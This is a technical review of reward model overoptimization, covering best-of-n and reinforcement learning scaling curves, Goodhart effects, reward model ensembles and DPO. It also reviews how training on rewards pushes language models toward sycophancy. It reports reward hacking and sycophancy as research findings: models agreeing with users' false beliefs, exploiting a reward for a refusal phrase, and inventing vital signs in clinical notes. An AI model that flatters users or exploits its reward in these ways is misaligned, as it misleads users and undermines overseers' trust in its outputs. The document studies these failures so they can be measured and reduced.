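Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The calculation assumes that the policy never writes the same answer twice. If a prompt has just two possible answers, each equally likely, the true KL can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The formula works well for long answers, which rarely repeat, and can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

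### The two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

In both formulas, $a$ describes how quickly gold reward rises at first and $b$ describes how strongly it bends downwards. The constants are fitted separately for each method, so the values for one can't be used for the other.

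The square root has some theoretical support. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, the gain in true reward can't exceed that maximum times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, even if the policy optimizes the true reward directly. The downward bend has no such derivation. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The RL formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

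If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$ for best-of-n, gold reward peaks at $d=a/(2b)=2.5$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or $n$ of about 1,400. If a better reward model halves $b$ to 0.1, the peak moves to $d=5$.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward, $b=0.2$ | Gold reward, $b=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
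| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

With $b=0.2$, ten samples already achieve more than 70% of the maximum gain, and the gain falls only slightly after the peak. With $b=0.1$, the peak is at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Nobody would see that reward model fail under best-of-n, but it might still fail under reinforcement learning, which usually moves the policy much further.

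A nat of KL doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in reinforcement learning and best-of-n, so it is hard to quantify how much further one goes than the other. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the answers and to make them worse. When they plotted gold reward against the small reward model's score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

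### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of $a$ fit reward models of every size, while $b$ fell steadily as the models grew, so gold reward peaked later and higher.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the reward models, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

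Policy size had little effect on overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model. The experiments covered only these two policy sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that peak gold scores tended to rise with the size of both the policy and the reward model, but it covers only 16 configurations and claims no universal law.

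A KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy, so a larger penalty had the same effect as stopping training sooner. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Can more labels prevent overoptimization?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL the policy may use, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

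$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

In this argument, the gold rewards of possible answers are modelled as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. A policy with a KL of $K$ can at best do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, which limits its gain to about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. So the gain also can't exceed roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$, and the lower limit applies.

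To test the part about labels, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and they trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-$n$ on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward each reward model achieved.

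For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. The data rule out much faster growth, because $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3% and $M$ only 57.1%. For the two larger models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$ when the labels had no noise.

Collecting more labels is therefore an inefficient way to protect against overoptimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The useful amount of KL grows like $\log M$, so doubling the labels allows about 0.7 nats more, roughly the increase from doubling $n$ in best-of-n sampling. To double the useful KL, a developer with 10,000 labels would need about 100 million.

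The theory may be too pessimistic about labels, because it assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the rest, and real reward models do generalize to new answers. In the experiment, Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best $n$, but a developer without a gold model wouldn't know where to stop. They didn't test human preferences or train a policy, and their rule covers the height of the peak but not how fast quality falls beyond it.

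It may be better to collect labels in rounds, so that raters judge the new kinds of answers the policy has learned to write. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement learning run into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. Going from one stage to two would add as much as going from two to four. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage, but did not test this. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

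### Why quality falls

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. Gao and colleagues used two of them, the regressional and extremal effects, to interpret their curves.

A *regressional* effect arises when the reward equals true quality plus random noise. Choosing the highest reward then partly means choosing lucky noise. If quality $q$ and noise $z$ are independent, normally distributed and average zero, an answer with reward $r$ has an expected quality of

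$$r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

When the two variances are equal, an answer with a reward of 4 has an expected quality of only 2, but that is still better than the 1.5 expected from an answer with a reward of 3. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates won't be the best players, but they will probably be better than average.

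In an *extremal* effect, optimization produces answers so unlike the usual ones that the relationship between reward and quality no longer holds. For example, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps.

Normally distributed noise slows the rise in quality but can't reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall, and therefore most of $b$, to extremal effects. They attribute the shortfall present from the start to regressional effects. This division resembles the earlier distinction between reward-model error and overoptimization.

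Quality can also fall without the policy finding new kinds of answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that random noise in the reward is enough if very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality. Among the highest-scoring answers, higher reward can then go with lower quality. The two causes are especially hard to distinguish in best-of-n, because the unchanged policy could have written every selected answer, even if only once in 60,000 attempts. Examining the answers may help distinguish them. If the top-scoring answers share a feature that was rare in the training pairs, such as extreme length, an extremal effect is more likely than scattered noise.

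A possible remedy for either effect is to avoid always taking the highest-scoring answer. Aminian and colleagues studied a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ answers at random, with higher-reward answers more likely to be picked. This reduced overoptimization, especially when the reward model was poor.

### Reward models that disagree

A developer without a gold model can train several reward models on the same labels and check whether they still give similar scores to the optimized policy's answers. If the policy is exploiting a quirk of one reward model, the others should score its answers lower.

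In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues compared reward models trained on human preference labels. They pretrained a small language model five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and turned each version into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out labels. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, those from other pretraining runs scored its picks much lower than it did. During reinforcement learning, the reward models increasingly disagreed on how to rank the policy's answers.

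An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, can prevent a policy from exploiting any single one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five in a gold-reward experiment where they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. Under best-of-n, taking the lowest of the five scores stopped overoptimization, as did subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, but averaging the scores did not. In reinforcement learning, the two successful methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold reward.

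Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human labels. On a summarization task, best-of-n answers beat the SFT model's answers 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. But some failures persisted with every ensemble. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries became twice as long.

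Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why such failures survive. Suppose each reward model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u$, all independent of one another. With $J$ reward models,

$$\text{variance of the average error}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

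If the error shared by all the reward models and the error independent to each both have a variance of 1, a single model has an error variance of 2. Averaging the scores of five models reduces it to 1.2, but no number of models can bring it below 1. The shared error doesn't affect how much the models disagree, so they can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error, because the same scores would result if the answers really were that good.

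In one test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because errors were measured against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

An ensemble is therefore more informative when it removes a failure than when it doesn't. If the failure disappears, it probably came from errors specific to individual reward models. If it remains, the reward models may share a fault from similar pretraining, or they may have learned it from the labels because raters preferred the flawed answers or missed the flaw.

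Lists show how hard overoptimization can be to recognise. In the preference data, they were about as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, which suggests that the raters didn't much care about them. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues edited answers to change only the formatting, people strongly preferred lists. The raters in the preference data may have liked lists too, with other differences between the answers hiding that preference.

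### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

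The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased, and Gao and colleagues' RL formula described the curve well. With a weak constraint, most runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) found that several direct alignment methods peaked at 30% to 40% of the data.

The smallest model deteriorated soonest, whereas policy size hardly mattered in Gao and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a DPO policy also serves as the reward model. DPO treats the change in an answer's log-probability as its reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

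Without a reward score to compare it with, a falling win rate could also mean that the model is memorizing its training pairs or getting worse at writing. Rafailov and colleagues checked whether the implied reward could serve as a warning and found that its accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to how good the policy's summaries were.

### What a gold reward leaves out

Gao and colleagues show how best-of-n answered one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n=10$, the small reward model picked "A sponge". With $n=100$, it picked an answer about a tornado. Its reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34, which looks like a small case of overoptimization. With $n=30{,}000$, it picked an answer about potholes letting water damage the road, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

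In the experiment, the gold model's scores define quality, so it can't be wrong, even about the riddle that most people would say it got wrong. The design therefore excludes rater preference and rater error, and Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation. If the gold model had learned from its raters to favour flattery, an increasingly flattering policy would seem to be improving.

The gold model can also share faults with the reward models it checks. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data. They found more overoptimization when they used PaLM 2.

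A gold model that predicted people's verdicts perfectly could still miss a serious failure. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, for instance, a gold model that reproduced the evaluators' verdicts would have scored the policies higher after training, although the policies' accuracy had barely changed.

A developer could distinguish overoptimization from rater error and rater preference by having both ordinary and informed raters judge answers from several points in a training run. If the reward rises while ordinary raters' approval falls, the policy is overoptimizing the reward model. If ordinary raters' approval keeps rising while informed raters' approval falls, the policy is exploiting rater error. If informed raters' approval also rises while accuracy falls, they may prefer the less accurate answers.

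## Is the reward or the optimizer at fault?

When a policy gets worse during feedback training, the reward model may give bad answers high scores, or the problem may be how the optimizer increased the reward. Developers can investigate with an ablation, an experiment that changes only one component. They keep the reward model, starting policy and test prompts fixed, then compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, or weak optimization with strong.

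Best-of-$n$ sampling is a useful comparison because it doesn't train the policy. If a failure also becomes more common as $n$ grows, reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, and the reward model must be scoring some flawed answers above sound ones.

A failure that appears only under reinforcement learning is harder to explain. The policy may have learned a habit on the training prompts and applied it to the test prompts. It may have found, through exploration, answers that the starting policy would hardly ever write. Or it may just have moved further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did, in which case a large enough $n$ might produce the same failure.

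### How the reward changes the share of agreeing answers

Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of a reward on sycophancy. For a single prompt in which the user states a false belief, $A$ is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user, and $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $w/Z$, where $w=e^{r/\beta}$ is the answer's weight and $Z$ is the average weight.

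The new share of agreeing answers is therefore $\mathbb{E}[Aw]/Z$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the starting policy's answers. The old share is $\mathbb{E}[A]$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[w]/Z$ because $\mathbb{E}[w]=Z$. Subtracting the old share from the new one gives

$$\text{change in agreeing share}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Aw]-\mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,w)}{Z}.$$

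The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have larger weights than average. Since every answer here either agrees or corrects, the change also equals

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of correcting ones. Optimization makes the policy more sycophantic exactly when $m_1>m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small for a model that almost always corrects the user, so such a model changes little unless the weights are very different.

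Under weak optimization, $\beta$ is large and $w$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. Sycophancy then changes by about $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the reward tilt, so it rises at first if agreeing answers score higher on average. With $p=0.3$, $\beta=10$ and a tilt of 0.5, it rises by about one percentage point. Stronger optimization gives increasing weight to the highest scores, so the average score becomes a poor predictor of the change in sycophancy.

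Best-of-n follows a similar formula with different weights. An answer's weight is $nU^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than it does. The same factor appeared in the KL calculation. If no two answers tie, the same subtraction gives a change of $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,U^{n-1})$.

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Doubling every reward wouldn't alter its choices, but would have the same effect on training with a KL penalty as halving $\beta$. If a share $p$ of the original answers agree, best-of-2 changes that share by $p(1-p)(2q-1)$, where $q$ is the chance that a random agreeing answer outscores a random correcting one. So best-of-2 depends on how often agreeing answers outscore correcting ones, whereas weak training with a KL penalty depends on the average margin between them.

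These formulas describe an ideal optimizer, but similar reasoning has had some success in predicting the results of real training runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours change during reinforcement learning from how common they are after SFT and how much the reward favours them. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

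### From rater bias to reward tilt

Shapira and colleagues show that if a reward model learns the raters' choices exactly, the reward tilt equals the raters' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one.

Raters can choose the agreeing answer most of the time and still produce a negative tilt. Suppose all corrections are equally good, 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60\approx-0.09$.

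If half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user, very weak training with a KL penalty would make the policy slightly less sycophantic, but best-of-2 sampling would raise the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 70%, because nine in ten agreeing answers outrank every correction. Both methods use the same labels and reward model, so changing only the optimizer can turn a decrease in sycophancy into an increase.

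A reward model that mispredicts the raters' choices may have a different tilt, but only within a limit. Suppose the raters' choice probabilities and the reward model's predictions all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and differ by $\varepsilon$ on average. The tilt can then fall short of the raters' average log-odds by at most $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. If the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the average error is five percentage points, the limit is 0.31. Raters who choose agreement 60% of the time in every pair have log-odds of 0.41, so this reward model must favour agreement too. With an average error of ten points, the limit rises to 0.625, so the reward model might not favour agreement.

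### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Those written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the rate was similar for all three reward models.

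On most prompts, the rewards favoured correcting the user. Whether optimization makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on how many prompts have rewards that favour agreeing, how strongly the rewards favour agreeing or correcting on each prompt, and how often the model agreed to begin with.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and ran best-of-n on answers from a different language model. As $n$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on those with a negative tilt. The tilt therefore predicted the direction of change for answers that were not used to measure it.

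A version of that second model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version. But Shapira and colleagues don't say whether its developers used the same reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect.

The 30% to 40% figure has two problems. First, instructions to support the user may produce a more encouraging style as well as more agreement, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Second, their list of prompts includes a template in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one of their examples asks for the model's favourite colour, where agreeing with the user does no harm. If such prompts count towards the figure, it overstates how often the rewards favour false beliefs.

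The tests also measured reward models, not raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. But their theory assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data, which excludes most such failures.

### How a weak test can mislead

Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with a false belief and half correct it. Each correction gets a reward of 1. One in ten agreeing answers gets a reward of 5, perhaps because it sounds unusually authoritative, and the other nine get 0. The agreeing answers average 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the corrections, so the tilt is −0.5.

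Best-of-n returns a correction if none of the $n$ answers scores 5 and at least one scores 1. Since 5% of all answers score 5 and 45% score 0, the probability of this is $0.95^n-0.45^n$. In all other cases it returns an agreeing answer.

| $n$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing share | 50% | 30% | 23% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

A developer who tested only up to $n=4$, or who looked only at the tilt, would wrongly conclude that this reward model reduces sycophancy. With two draws, a correction usually beats an agreeing answer, but with 32 draws there is an 81% chance that at least one answer scores 5. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a reward favours agreement on average but a few excellent corrections win under strong optimization.

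Training with a KL penalty instead barely lowers the agreeing share, to about 49% at $\beta=6$, before raising it to 56% at $\beta=2$ and 85% at $\beta=1$. Best-of-2 depends only on how answers rank, and most agreeing answers rank last, while the KL-penalized optimum also depends on how far ahead in reward the best agreeing answers are.

The smallest penalty on agreement that stops the share from rising is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In this example it is 0 at $\beta=6$, 0.5 at $\beta=2$ and about 1.8 at $\beta=1$, so a penalty chosen under weaker optimization (higher $\beta$) would be too small under stronger optimization.

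Rarer exceptions are easier to miss. If only one agreeing answer in 1,000 scored 5, best-of-32 would return an agreeing answer less than 2% of the time, and a sample of 64 agreeing answers would probably contain no high-scoring ones. Yet the ideal policy at $\beta=0.5$ would agree 76% of the time. A team that saw agreement rise this much in training might blame reinforcement learning, although the reward model was at fault and best-of-n had missed the problem because n was too small. Whether a real training run approaches the ideal policy depends on exploration, because the policy has to write one of the high-scoring answers before it can learn to write more.

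Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, demonstrated the problem with a real language model. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, choosing only between that answer and the right one. It chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The same model, instructed to reward agreement, also provided the reward. The researchers calculated the optimal policy directly from the probabilities and rewards, and at $\beta=0.25$ that policy chose the wrong answer 37.7% of the time. They ran no reinforcement learning, so no training algorithm can have caused the increase.

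They then tried to repair the reward by replacing its scores with correct ones on a sample of answers. When the sample came from the starting model, 97% of the answers were right, and the optimized policy still had an error rate above 33% after 256 labels. Another method sampled more of the answers that optimization might produce, about half of which were wrong, and 256 labels brought the error rate down to 2.1%.

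Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same pattern when a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes and overvalued those with invented vital signs. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented details. The share rose to 19.8% after the researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the starting model and trained the model with DPO. When the eight notes came from the other sampling method, the share fell to 1.0%. Another AI model labelled the notes in place of physicians.

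### Comparing optimizers

Sharma and colleagues made an early comparison using the reward model for Claude 2. For best-of-n, they took 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They also measured sycophancy at several points during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. They looked at feedback sycophancy (praising work more if the user likes it), answer sycophancy (changing an answer to suit the user's guess) and mimicry sycophancy (repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem).

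Best-of-n sampling reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, but feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning. In a second run with a different Anthropic reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, while mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

Mimicry therefore fell under best-of-n and rose under reinforcement learning, although the reward model was the same. This doesn't establish that the optimizer is at fault, because the experiments also had different starting policies. The covariance formula depends on which answers the starting policy produces, so the same reward model can make one policy more sycophantic and another less. Best-of-n also chose among answers to the test prompts, while reinforcement learning used a separate mix of training prompts. In addition, $n=32$ allows at most about 2.5 nats of KL, probably much less than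 the reinforcement learning used. A cleaner comparison would start both methods from the same SFT model and continue best-of-n to a much larger $n$.

Different reinforcement-learning algorithms can also do different amounts of damage with the same flawed reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automated reward to train models that answer questions about images. In their most extreme test, a model earned 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and lost 1 point for anything else. Another AI model then judged how many of the trained models' answers exploited the reward.

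| Algorithm | Exploiting answers, by size of model |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion parameters, 45.5% at 8 billion |

The reward was at fault in every run, and the algorithm affected how much the policy exploited it. Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO resists exploitation because it scales each answer's reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, which weakens extreme rewards. But in the smallest model, GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high reward and RLOO the fastest, so GRPO might have caught up with more training. Comparing the models at the same reward would help show whether the algorithms find different answers or the same ones at different speeds.

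### When the reward is correct

Reinforcement learning can produce sycophancy even when the reward contains no error. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each training prompt mentioned another person's suggested answer. When these suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests.

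With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, so a model that couldn't do the arithmetic did better in training by following suggestions that were right half the time. This strategy failed in the tests, where every suggestion was wrong. Best-of-n with the same reward would not have this problem, because it would score each test answer directly and pick a correct one whenever the model had written one. Reinforcement learning instead stores what worked in training in the model's weights, and the model applies it to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues' formulas can't capture this because they treat each prompt separately. The obvious remedy is to change the training prompts, for instance by making the suggestions less reliable.

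Soubki and colleagues tracked the change with a more general covariance formula, known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. Let $\omega$ be an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before, and let $s$ be 1 if the answer follows the suggestion and 0 otherwise. The update changes the share of answers that follow the suggestion by $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$. Setting $\omega=w/Z$ gives Shapira and colleagues' result.

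The estimates closely matched direct measurements of sycophancy, which confirms that the formula works for real updates. But because calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, the formula can show that an update made the model more sycophantic but can't predict this from the reward alone.

### Changing the reward and keeping the optimizer

The reverse ablation replaces the reward model and keeps the policy and optimizer the same. Sharma and colleagues did this by prompting Claude 2's reward model to favor truthful responses. Best-of-n sampling with the prompted reward model produced less sycophancy than with the original on all three measures. The original reward model had also reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, so a reward model can improve a policy and still leave much of the failure uncorrected.

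In its misconception study, "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" replaced Claude 2's reward model with an oracle, an ideal reward model that picks a truthful answer whenever there is one. Each reward model chose one of 4,096 answers that a model had written under instructions to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model and about 25% of the time with the oracle.

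The remaining 25% comes from the policy. For those misconceptions, none of its 4,096 answers clearly refuted the false belief, so no reward model could have selected one that did. For the other 50 percentage points, the policy had written a truthful answer, but Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. A policy without instructions to deceive would presumably write truthful answers more often, so an oracle would fail in fewer cases. The comparison doesn't show whether human raters would have made the same choices as the reward model, because nobody asked them to judge these answers.

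## Was the failure there before feedback training?

Researchers can test this by asking the same questions of each saved version (checkpoint) of a model, from the base model through the SFT and preference-trained models to the final release. If the SFT model already gives the flawed answer as often as the final one, later training on ratings can't have introduced the failure, though it may have failed to remove it. Few developers publish their checkpoints, so most of this work uses small open models, such as OLMo and Tülu from the Allen Institute for AI. In a rare result of this kind for a commercial model, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning.

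Measurements of sycophancy in base models have disagreed from the start, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, strengthened it. But that same year, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

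### Why base models are hard to test

A base model may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain prompt ending in "Answer:" and cut off any further questions the models invented. On one benchmark they also had an AI judge remove incoherent answers.

Even a coherent base model may change its answer for no particular reason. A model that picks at random between two options will abandon half of its correct answers whatever the user says. Huang and Cai therefore included a neutral follow-up, in which the user only mentions looking at the question again that evening. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed its answer 46% of the time after this remark. Without a neutral follow-up, researchers could mistake such changes for sycophancy.

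Other researchers read the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer letters of a multiple-choice question, instead of having it write free text. This gives base models and assistants the same task, but it doesn't show what either would write in a longer conversation. The method also failed for the OLMo 2 base model, which Yao and colleagues had to leave out of their conversation tests because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

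### Three models, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy with three benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers questions about mathematics or medicine, and the user argues against its correct answers, sometimes with invented evidence and citations. In Perez and colleagues' opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask which of two positions the model supports. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and counts how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers.

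| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
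| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those increases were in OLMo 3, whose score rose on every benchmark.

The headline figure, that SFT models had at least 92% of the preference-trained score, comes from Tülu 3, whose SFT version scored 84.8% on the opinion test and whose preference-trained version scored 92.0%. But a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on that test. Measured from 50%, the SFT version had only 83% of the preference-trained version's tendency to agree.

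The largest increase after SFT came in OLMo 3's last training stage, when its agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points. That stage used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is meant to reward answers that a program can check. Training without raters can evidently make a model more agreeable, as it did in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

The base models' high SycEval scores are hard to interpret because SycEval has no neutral follow-up, so some answers may have changed only because the model had to answer again. The table also doesn't show that SmolLM3's score fell to 24.5% after mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and SFT, and that SFT then more than doubled it.

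ELEPHANT gives the clearest evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matters. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply during SFT in all three models. Accepting the user's premise was already common in the base models and changed less.

### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find which training data were responsible. They gave each model prompts in which a user states an opinion, followed by an answer that either agrees or disagrees. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between the two cases to get a direction associated with agreement. To check this direction, they added it to the activations as the model wrote. Sycophancy rose by 26.5 points out of 100 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3.

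They then measured how strongly each training example activated this direction. On average, SFT and preference data scored similarly in SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But SFT used roughly 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

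The number of examples is a poor guide to their influence, because preference training learns from the difference between two answers. In all three models' preference data, the winning answers scored higher on average than the losing ones. The score may partly reflect a cheerful tone, since the top datasets contained many words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". Yang and colleagues describe the scores as suggestive, not as proof of what caused the sycophancy.

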